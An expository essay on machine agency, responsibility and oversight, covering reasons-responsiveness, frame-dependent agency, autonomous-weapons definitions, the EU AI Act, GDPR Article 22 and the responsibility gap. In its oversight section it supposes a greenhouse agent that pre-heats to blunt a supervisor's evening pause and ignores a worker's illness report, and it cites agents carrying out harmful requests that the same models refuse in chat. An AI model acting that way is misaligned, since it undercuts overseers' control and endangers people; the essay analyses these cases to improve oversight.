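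Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, will object that this assumes its conclusion. On their view, a state is a belief about a dog if dogs normally cause it and it leads to suitable actions, and there is no further fact about whether it means anything "for" the system. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't give a system's states meaning. But functionalism concerns the causal organisation inside a system as well as its outputs. A functionalist can deny that Block's conversation machine understands anything and still think that a network with the right internal organisation would.

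If Keshet's "intrinsic" means something beyond any functional role, the premise begs the question against functionalists and needs independent support from Searle's arguments. If it doesn't, we can test for it. Keshet says that people who make a promise can later recognise whether they kept it, and can stand by it or repudiate it. An examiner could look for these abilities in language agents, and the results might differ between agents.

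Keshet also cites the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of explaining how symbols get their meaning if a system connects them only with other symbols. This worry is stronger for a model that has only processed text than for an agent like Voyager, whose code fails if the code is wrong about the game. Keshet extends the argument to models that also process images and sound, citing evidence that their answers still depend mostly on text. That is a limitation of particular models that better training could reduce.

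Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about responsibility. A dog that picks one of two paths makes no commitment, but most people would say it chose. List allows for this by treating free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and thinks that great apes plausibly have free will although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

### Responding to some reasons and missing others

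John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), offer a standard between List's and Keshet's. They ask whether the mechanism that produced an action responds to reasons, meaning considerations for or against acting. Responding to reasons takes both receptivity, the ability to recognise them, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. For moral responsibility, they require the mechanism to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern that includes some moral ones. They require much less reactivity, only that the mechanism would produce a different action in at least one possible case where there was sufficient reason for it.

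Fischer and Ravizza's test doesn't require that the agent could have done otherwise. They draw on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 imagined a person being watched by someone who is ready to make them act in a certain way but never has to step in. A machine version is easy to build with a filter that replaces any booking above €200 with the cheapest flight. If the agent books a €180 flight, it doesn't trigger the filter. The agent couldn't have ended up with a €240 flight, but the filter had no effect on what it did. Fischer and Ravizza would look only at the process that actually led to the booking.

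Consider again an agent that has to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C, and compare it with a thermostat:

| What happens | Thermostat | Greenhouse agent |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature falls to 18 °C | Turns the heater on | Turns the heater on |
| The forecast predicts a hard frost | No change | Starts heating early |
| Electricity will cost three times as much for an hour | No change | Heats beforehand, then waits |
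| A worker inside writes that the heat is making them ill | No change | Files the message and keeps heating |

The agent responds to many more reasons than the thermostat does, but not to the most important one. If it never treated the message as relevant to heating, it wasn't receptive to that reason. If it wrote in its plan that the heat could harm the worker and then sent the command "warmer" anyway, it recognised the reason but didn't react to it. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed in the second way when it skipped the extra measurements it had just recommended.

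Keshet gives an example of irregular receptivity. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, then in another conversation generate a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Keshet concludes that language models fail even this compatibilist test, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But the test concerns how behaviour changes with the reasons, so a mechanism built from correlations could pass it, just as one built from neurons can. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) also emphasises responsiveness to reasons, but uses it to explore whether deterministic language models could have the functional capacities of moral agents.

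An agent might respond to reasons involving electricity prices but not to those involving people's health, so it makes sense to test each kind of reason separately. The greenhouse agent seems to choose for a reason when it starts heating early before a frost, even though it does not seem fit to be held morally responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own, which is close to Keshet's requirement that agents regard their actions as theirs. The comparison with the thermostat can't test this, because it varies only the information the agent receives. An examiner could have the agent commit to stop heating whenever someone inside feels ill, then check whether it still does so a month later without a reminder.

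## Which system is being judged: boundaries, variables and timescales

If the greenhouse agent still honours its commitment after a month, this may be because a program saved the promise in a file and added it to the agent's context every morning. Whether the agent remembered depends on whether we count the file as part of the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every verdict on agency depends on choices like this, which together make up a reference frame.

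### Four properties and four choices

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four properties:

1. **Individuality:** a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. **Source of action:** the system produces its own actions and isn't just pushed around.
3. **Normativity:** the system has goals or norms.
4. **Adaptivity:** the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

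The list comes largely from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde base agency on self-maintenance. Their examples show why one or two of the properties aren't enough. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's body but follows none of the person's norms. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but the cat provides it.

To judge individuality, an observer must first draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing. Jiang (2019) describes a similar case in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before its neural network receives it, and this step can count as part of the agent or part of its environment. The program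 plays the same way on either view, but the best possible play may differ, because an agent that receives the full image could use details that are lost when the image is shrunk.

In a causal model, what counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the modeller includes. This is so even though some cases seem clear, such as a bird being the source of its wingbeats, or a wall hit by a wrecking ball not being the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues apply their test, which looks for decisions that would change if their effects changed, to the making of a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. These results are consistent,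 because somebody decided to make a particular thermometer in order to get correct readings.

To judge normativity, an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals count. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C. We can say that it has always pursued the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, but we chose that goal to fit its output, much as Dennett chose his lectern's wish to stay put.

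Under stricter principles, the broken thermostat no longer counts as having a goal, because the device description "always 20" is just as short and accurate as the description that gives it a goal. The thermostat would also fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. A frozen Go network plays different moves in different positions, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule for choosing moves counts. More generally, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that any agent in any environment behaves as if it were switching between other policies as its experience grows, and that infinitely many sets of policies fit this description. A thermostat, for example, switches between "always heat" and "never heat".

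The theorem applies even to the broken thermostat. Suppose one policy sets the target to 20 °C in even-numbered minutes and 25 °C in odd ones, and another does the reverse. A device that follows the first policy in even minutes and the second in odd ones will always have a target of 20 °C, so the broken thermostat behaves exactly like a device that is constantly adapting. Hardly anyone would choose this pair of policies, which shows that some frames are much less reasonable than others.

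Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, for later work. Some of their premises are also modest. For example, they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts about the source of action. This is a good reason to state the frame along with the verdict, but it doesn't show that plausible frames disagree about every system.

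### One language agent, four boundaries

In a variation of the earlier example, the agent still has to book the cheapest flight, but the traveller now has a suitcase. The €180 flight has a €70 suitcase fee, charged after booking, while the €240 flight includes a suitcase for free. The search results don't mention bags. The agent books the €180 flight and receives a receipt for €250.

We can isolate the boundary's effect by keeping the rest of the frame fixed. A system is the source of the booking if the last step that settles the booking happens inside the boundary. It has the goal if the goal is stored inside the boundary and changing that goal would change the booking. It adapts if it responds differently to the same outside input after the receipt than it did before.

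| Boundary | What marks it off | Source of the booking? | Has the goal "cheapest"? | Adapts after the receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A file of parameters | No, a program outside draws the token and runs the tool | No, the request comes from outside | No, the same text gives the same probabilities |
| Model with instructions, memory and tools | A running program | Yes, unless the user has to confirm | Yes, in its context | Yes, if it makes a note and the note is in its context next time |
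| That system plus its user | A shared task | Yes | Yes, and the user can replace it | Yes, and the user may decide to take the train |
| All of it plus the training process | Hard to say | Yes | Yes, alongside whatever the training rewards | Yes, and the next version may ask every user about bags |

The bare model does badly on every property we consider. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude in *Transforming Agency* that a language model fails even the individuality condition. "Defining Agency" requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, but a parameter file is a separate thing only because people store it as one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, excludes a single call to a model because the results of its output don't feed back into what it does next.

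Adding instructions, memory and tools brings in three of the missing properties, but this boundary can be drawn in more than one way. The same survey treats the goal as a condition of a particular run, not a component of the agent, which would move "cheapest" back outside. It is similarly unclear whether the notes belong inside. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that part of an agent's identity is active only when it is present where it can affect the next action, and that being in storage isn't enough. If the harness never loads the note about the €70 charge, the agent will repeat the mistake even though the note is on its disk.

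If the user has to press "confirm" before any booking, the agent only recommends a flight, and the booking comes from the agent and user together. *Physical AI* (2026), on machines that act through bodies, proposes three criteria for choosing a boundary: who has command authority, which outcomes are observable, and how responsibility is allocated. The confirm button gives command authority to the user. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) considers several dimensions of agency separately, including intention, execution and adaptation, and locates each in the human, the AI or a hybrid of the two. In the flight example, the user could intend to save money and the agent could run the search, while they learn about baggage charges together.

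Including the training process makes the system much more adaptable but also makes its boundary harder to draw. If the company trains on complaints, thousands of other travellers help determine what the next version does. The goal may change too. If the company rewards the model whenever users accept its first suggestion, the system may end up aiming for acceptance, even at a higher price.

These systems also change at different speeds. The note can affect the next search a minute later, while a new version may take months. The parameters stay constant over an afternoon but change over several years of new versions. Anyone who says that the agent "can't learn" has to say over what period. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask for something similar in biology, where the parts that hold an organism together decay and regenerate at different rates. They want anyone who makes a claim about agency to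 state its scale, so that evidence can refute the claim.

### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But their own test, which requires that an agent's rule for responding changes, also depends on a choice of variables. We could describe the same machine differently by counting its current rule as part of its internal state and treating the law by which that rule changes as the rule. The machine would then have a changing state and a fixed rule, so it couldn't be an agent under their test.

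Barandiaran and colleagues' deeper objection is that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, needs another observer, and so on without end. They avoid this regress by requiring an agent to draw its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane. They also require it to generate or internalise its own norms.

An example from physics suggests an answer to both objections. A passenger walks forward at 5 km/h towards the dining car of a train travelling at 100 km/h. The passenger's speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are matters of fact, and 50 km/h would be wrong in either frame. In both frames, the passenger is getting closer to the dining car. The track isn't an observer, so the train would move relative to it even if nobody were watching. Similarly, a frame for agency is a set of definitions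 that anyone can apply, so the regress doesn't start.

A cell's membrane gives biologists a good reason to draw the system's boundary there. But a human body also maintains itself, as do the cells inside it, so self-maintenance alone doesn't determine which of these nested systems to judge.

Some facts about agents are also the same in every frame. Jiang points out that the average reward a fixed policy earns from a given starting point doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. The average amount travellers pay for the agent's bookings is one example. The lowest average they could pay does depend on the boundary, because a system that includes the user can take the suitcase into account, while one that receives only the listed fares can't.

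The comparison with velocity fails in one respect. A physicist can convert a speed from one frame to another, here by adding 100 km/h, but Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting judgments of agency. If one examiner judges the bare model and another judges the model with its tools, there is no general way to calculate the second verdict from the first.

Abel and colleagues mention that frames could be chosen by how well they predict, an idea they link to the intentional stance, but they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. For language agents, some of the evidence against using the bare model as the frame is collected in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026). In one experiment, a simple harness raised a model's success at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.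 In another, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when they ran as agents. The model together with its harness is therefore a better frame for predicting what an agent will do.

The best frame also depends on what we want to predict. To predict tomorrow's bookings, an airline needs to know the agent's instructions and notes, and knowing the training process adds little. To predict how next year's version will handle baggage charges, it needs to know what the company rewards in training.

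The frame also has to stay the same when we compare two systems. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agenthood depend on the chosen level of description and time horizon, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only when those choices match. It would be unfair to conclude that a thermostat adapts better than a language model if we included the thermostat's designers but left out the model's training process.

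People who agree on a frame can still disagree about the facts. Suppose two engineers agree that the flight agent is the model with its instructions, memory and tools, and that it has a week to adapt. One expects it to check baggage charges after the €250 receipt, and the other expects it to choose the lowest listed fare again. They can repeat the search to find out who is right. People can also criticise the frame itself. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and change, which rules out "what the agent really wants" unless someone can say how to measure and change it.

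The engineers should choose the frame before they repeat the search. Suppose the agent books the €180 flight again but adds a warning about bags. An engineer who chooses the frame afterwards can count the warning as adaptation or ignore it, depending on which verdict they prefer.

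## Human oversight of triggers and of systems that choose

Before checking a machine, a supervisor has to decide what the check should cover. For a tripwire, it makes sense to include the person who lays it, because that person decides everything the wire will do. For a language agent, the check has to cover its instructions, memory and tools, and has to continue after someone switches the agent on.

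### Checking a trigger and checking an agent

The main things to check about a trigger are the condition that sets it off and where someone has placed it. An engineer can check the condition by measurement. A thermostat, for example, can be put in a climate chamber and taken from 0 °C to 40 °C in steps of a tenth of a degree, once with the heater on and once with it off. The resulting 802 readings cover, to that precision, everything the thermostat can do.

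Checking the place takes more judgment. A pull on a tripwire is a good sign of an intruder if the wire crosses the door of a locked ammunition store, but not if it crosses a path that children take to school. The supervisor has to ask what else could pull the wire there and how long it will stay armed, since a path that is empty tonight may be busy in a month. The supervisor has to do nearly all of this before anyone arms the device.

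A supervisor can't list every case for a system that adapts or plans. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and a language agent's context can contain almost any text, so tests give only statistical evidence. If an agent makes serious mistakes at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs of the flight-booking agent are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 bad bookings a day if it makes 100,000. This estimate assumes that customers' requests resemble the tests.

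Knowing the system's goal helps people predict what it will do in untested cases. If the greenhouse agent's only goal is to keep the temperature at 20 °C, it may run a diesel heater with the vents closed during a power cut. Testers can create such conditions in a simulation or an empty greenhouse.

The supervisor also needs a chance to intervene. A tripwire works the same way whether or not somebody is about to disarm it, but an agent that plans may adjust to an interruption it expects. If the supervisor pauses the heating every evening to save electricity, the agent may start heating the greenhouse to 24 °C in the afternoon so that the pause has less effect. The goal of a warm greenhouse and a correct prediction about the evening are enough to lead to this, even if the agent has no wish to resist the supervisor.

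### What each account tells an overseer to examine

An overseer who uses the statistical accounts, such as those of Orseau and colleagues and of MacDermott and colleagues, needs records of both what the system observed and what it did. A month of commands from the greenhouse agent may fit both "keep the plants at 20 °C" and "keep the electricity bill low" if the weather was mild. The overseer should look for days on which these goals required different commands, or arrange some. The records contain only what someone thought to log, so they may not reveal a goal that concerns something else.

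One test, based on Kenton and colleagues' causal account, is to change what an action leads to and see whether the system adapts. The overseer can apply it to the afternoon heating by running the agent once with a working pause button and once after disconnecting the button and telling the agent so. If the agent heats early only when the button works, it is probably doing so because of the pause.

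On the same account, a frozen policy gets much of its goal-directedness from the process that created it, so the overseer also has to find out what the developers rewarded in training, which data they used and who can approve a new version. The equivalent for a tripwire is to question the person who laid it.

An overseer who takes the intentional stance writes down what the system probably believes and wants, then checks each safeguard against that list. Marking the Medicare files as private would only have corrected a false belief that they were open. A password the agent can't get protects the files whatever the agent believes, so the overseer should prefer safeguards that work under several combinations of beliefs and goals.

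| Account | What to examine | For a tripwire | For the greenhouse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Records of behaviour | The tensions at which it fired in tests | Readings, messages and commands over several weeks |
| Causal intervention | Responses to changed consequences, and the creation process | The orders and plans of whoever laid it | Runs with a reversed tool or a disconnected button, and what training rewarded |
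| Intentional stance | Attributed beliefs and goals | Nothing that the threshold doesn't already show | What it takes to be true and permitted, and what it is trying to achieve |

### Is a landmine an autonomous weapon?

Governments have had to decide which weapons need special oversight, and since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A landmine is a good test of any definition of them because it works like a tripwire but attacks without anyone choosing the victim.

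The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as ones that, after activation, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Such a weapon applies force when its sensors measure something, such as heat, movement or weight, that fits a general target profile.

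The ICRC holds that a person always makes the decision to attack, even with a weapon much more complex than a mine, so its position doesn't imply that mines choose their victims. Its concern is that the user doesn't know exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. That is as true of someone who lays a mine as of someone who launches a drone to search for tanks.

The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 update as the directive's first major change since 2012. But the directive's scope clause excludes mines by name, along with unguided munitions, so a mine falls outside the policy whether or not it "selects"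 anything.

The UN texts are harder to apply. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the June 2026 draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A weapon is still covered if people set the category of targets in advance, but not if the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. At the group's meeting on 4 September, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose (United Nations transcript). A particular formation that the attackers had identified would count as a specific group, but a class of targets would not.

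Whether a mine can "identify" a target depends on what the word means. Sari finds five senses in the group's debates. In the weakest, a weapon identifies a target just by detecting it with a sensor, as a mine does. In the now dominant sense, a weapon scans its surroundings and matches what it finds against a stored profile. A mine doesn't scan, but an anti-vehicle mine that ignores a person's weight and explodes under a truck applies a crude profile.

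Sari excludes mines from the definition because they typically apply no discriminating criteria and "merely react to environmental stimuli". In everyday usage, selecting means preferring one candidate to another, and a mine does not compare candidates. Sari reports that many delegations also consider mines outside the definition, partly because a separate CCW protocol already covers them.

Sari contrasts the mine with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over an area looking for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known hostile ones and attacks any that matches. Sari counts this as genuine target selection. But if the Harpy finds only one radar, it compares the signal only with its library, so like the mine, it doesn't choose between targets. Its condition for attacking is far more detailed than a mine's, and it searches for something that meets that condition. Neither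 difference shows that the Harpy weighs alternatives, but an overseer needs to know about both, because a detailed condition can exclude more wrong targets, while a search exposes more places to attack.

The United Kingdom took a different view of target selection in 2018. According to Sari, it suggested that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect targets using parameters that a person specifies but can't select them by its own reasoning. On that view, a machine that does little more than apply a condition set by someone else doesn't select targets, and the Harpy, like the mine, probably wouldn't count as selecting them.

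| Text | What the weapon does without a person | Is a landmine inside? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Selects and engages | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Selects and engages | No, because the scope clause excludes mines |
| UN draft, June 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages | Many delegations think not, but the wording doesn't settle it |

### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The US directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The UN group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

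The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact meaning, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on Fischer and Ravizza's work on responsiveness to reasons. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

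A tripwire on a path fails the tracking condition because it fires at a child as readily as at a soldier. It may well meet the tracing condition, since the person who laid it knew what it would do. A language agent could do better at tracking because it could recognize a child, but it would do worse at tracing if nobody involved understood how it would behave. A rule that tests only whether a machine responds intelligently to its surroundings would miss this tracing failure, which is the source of the responsibility gap.

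The December draft lists more practical measures. States should limit the types of targets, the length and area of the operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself. These limits would suit a tripwire as well as a drone, because they restrict where and for how long the condition for attack can be met. Another measure, meant for machines that adapt, prohibits a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

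The ICRC wants the user to assess every possible strike before activating a weapon. Each strike has to be lawful, whoever or whatever might trigger it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user can assess them all only by limiting the number of possible outcomes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target when the user launches the weapon but a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status, so the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. It considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be unlawful, because a commander can't reasonably anticipate what they will do.

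Sari disagrees about when the checking can end. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon attacks, so the user, who knows only the category of target at activation, can't fulfill it in full at that point, and part of the verification falls to the machine. The ICRC rejects this because it holds that people can't delegate legal judgments to machines. If Sari is right, an overseer who checks the weapon's condition and location beforehand also has to know how well it verifies a target in the final seconds.

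The requirements most relevant to adaptive systems were the hardest to keep in the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that the December draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July 2026 the draft required all three, as well as explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep them. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and it no longer includes any of the four requirements. A commander can oversee a mine without them because its rule is a single threshold, but a person overseeing a learned policy will find it hard to judge what it will do without evidence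 that it is predictable.

Governments also differ on how much supervision the remaining words require. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" don't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

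### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference of the CCW in Geneva. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

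Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the second phrase was gone. On 21 November the conference agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

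According to Jurist, the expert group will work on this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. For now, the experts' report offers a working definition that creates no treaty obligations.

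### Rules that people wrote and rules that a machine infers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) draws a similar line between AI and ordinary software, though it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a network still meets the definition after its parameters are frozen.

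Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", so an ordinary thermostat does not meet the definition. A thermostat that learned from sensor data when the residents usually come home, and heated the house in advance, probably would.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines distinguish between building a system and using it, and a feature in the definition need not be present in both phases. A frozen Go network can therefore meet the definition even though it no longer learns, because its developers derived its rule from data.

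The guidelines exclude several kinds of simple software, including basic data processing and a program that always predicts the historical average price of a share. They also exclude classical heuristics, giving the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a hand-written formula. Such a program compares the outcomes of its moves, so it would pass some of the earlier tests for choice. A neural network that maps each position straight to a move, without looking ahead, would be covered. The Act's test is therefore closer to Dretske's question of how a machine got its rule than to the question of whether it weighs outcomes.

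This has some justification for oversight. The authors of the chess program can read its formula and explain why it preferred a move, while nobody can read a network's parameters in the same way. But the boundary is hard to apply in two places:

- **Expert systems:** The Act includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The guidelines mention early expert systems for medical diagnosis. People wrote the rules for these too, though the program combines them to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down.
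- **Simple statistics:** The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. It is therefore unclear whether some ordinary credit scores fall under the Act.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, avoid trusting its output too much, and override or stop the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems but did not propose changing the definition of an AI system.

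### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies a different test. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

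Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even if the machine infers nothing. Suppose a bank's computer refuses every applicant who earns less than €20,000 a year. An employee wrote the whole rule, so the computer is a trigger and the AI Act doesn't cover it. But the refusal is an automated decision with a significant effect on the applicant, so Article 22 applies.

It is harder to say what counts as a decision when a person takes the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied information about her. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

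On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank or other third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan if the score is too low. The Court of Justice also pointed out that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it would have made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know the method.

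An auditor could test how strongly a bank relies on a score by giving its loan officers 100 pairs of test applications that are identical except for the score. If the officers refuse 95 of the applications with a low score and 10 of those with a high one, changing the score alters the outcome in about 85% of pairs (assuming that nobody is refused only because of a high score). Even if an officer signs every letter, the officers are then adding little judgment of their own.

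In guidance revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. The same standard would apply to the "confirm" button in the flight-booking example. A user who sees only "Book for €180?" can stop the booking but can't tell that a suitcase will cost another €70.

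The court has since made it easier to examine such scores. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, and in February 2025 the court ruled in her case that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula isn't enough if they can't understand it. Later that year the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. One change would allow an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

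### Regulating effects whatever the mechanism

These rules classify the same machines differently. A mine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but not under the US directive, and the bank's income rule falls under Article 22 but not the AI Act. One response is to regulate machines by what they do to people rather than by how they produce their output.

Anti-personnel mines show that states can ban a weapon without first deciding whether it chooses its victims. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed at least 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has 162 states parties. But a ban doesn't guarantee lasting agreement, since Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn from the treaty.

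Focusing on mechanism can also leave out dangerous systems. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, points out that AI that only advises human commanders doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, yet its use may lead to many more civilian deaths. A commander who accepts nearly every recommendation is much like a loan officer who follows nearly every score.

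The ICRC, for example, proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the CCW's definition of a mine, and it would cover both a drone that recognises human shapes and a device that responds to weight. The laws of war already prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, whatever technology they use.

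A machine's effects become visible only after it acts, so an overseer who has to approve it beforehand has to predict them. The evidence needed for a good prediction depends on the mechanism. It would be wasteful to demand training records for a thermostat, and dangerous to approve a language agent after 802 readings.

Regulators can therefore decide which machines need supervision based on the harm they could cause, and how to supervise them based on how they work. Suppose a law banned greenhouse heating systems that make the people inside ill. For a thermostat, an inspector could test the switching temperatures once and fit a cut-off at 30 °C. The greenhouse agent would need the same cut-off, wired so that the agent can't change it. The inspector would also have to test how the agent responds to messages like the one from the sick worker, and repeat those tests whenever the developer changes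 the model, its instructions or its tools.

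## Who is responsible when a machine acts

Suppose the inspector approves the greenhouse agent, and a month later it heats the greenhouse to 42 °C and a worker inside collapses. People who ask who is responsible may be asking any of four different questions.

An engineer may want to know what caused the collapse. The agent's command to the heater was one cause, just as a loose roof tile can cause an injury. A safety official may want to know who is accountable, meaning who has to explain what happened and put it right. The worker's lawyer looks for someone who is liable, meaning someone a court will order to pay, sometimes even if that person took every reasonable care. The worker's family may want to know whom to blame. Blame is fair only if that person knew or should have known of the danger and could have done something about it.

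A grower who followed the manual exactly may therefore have to explain the accident and compensate the worker without deserving any blame.

### Matthias's argument

With an ordinary heater, the manual helps us divide the blame. If the heater works as described and the grower sets it too high, we blame the grower. If it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. A machine that learns may do something that no manual describes, even though nothing has broken.

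Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such machines can leave nobody to blame. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do.
3. So neither of them is morally responsible for what it does.
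4. The machine can't bear moral responsibility either.
5. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is morally responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree. The more complex the technology and the less people can directly control it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

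The argument depends on what "predict" means. Someone who lays a tripwire across a public path can't predict who will trip it or when, but we blame them because they could predict that somebody might. Similarly, a developer who can't predict an agent's next command may know from tests that it sometimes ignores messages about people's health. The argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

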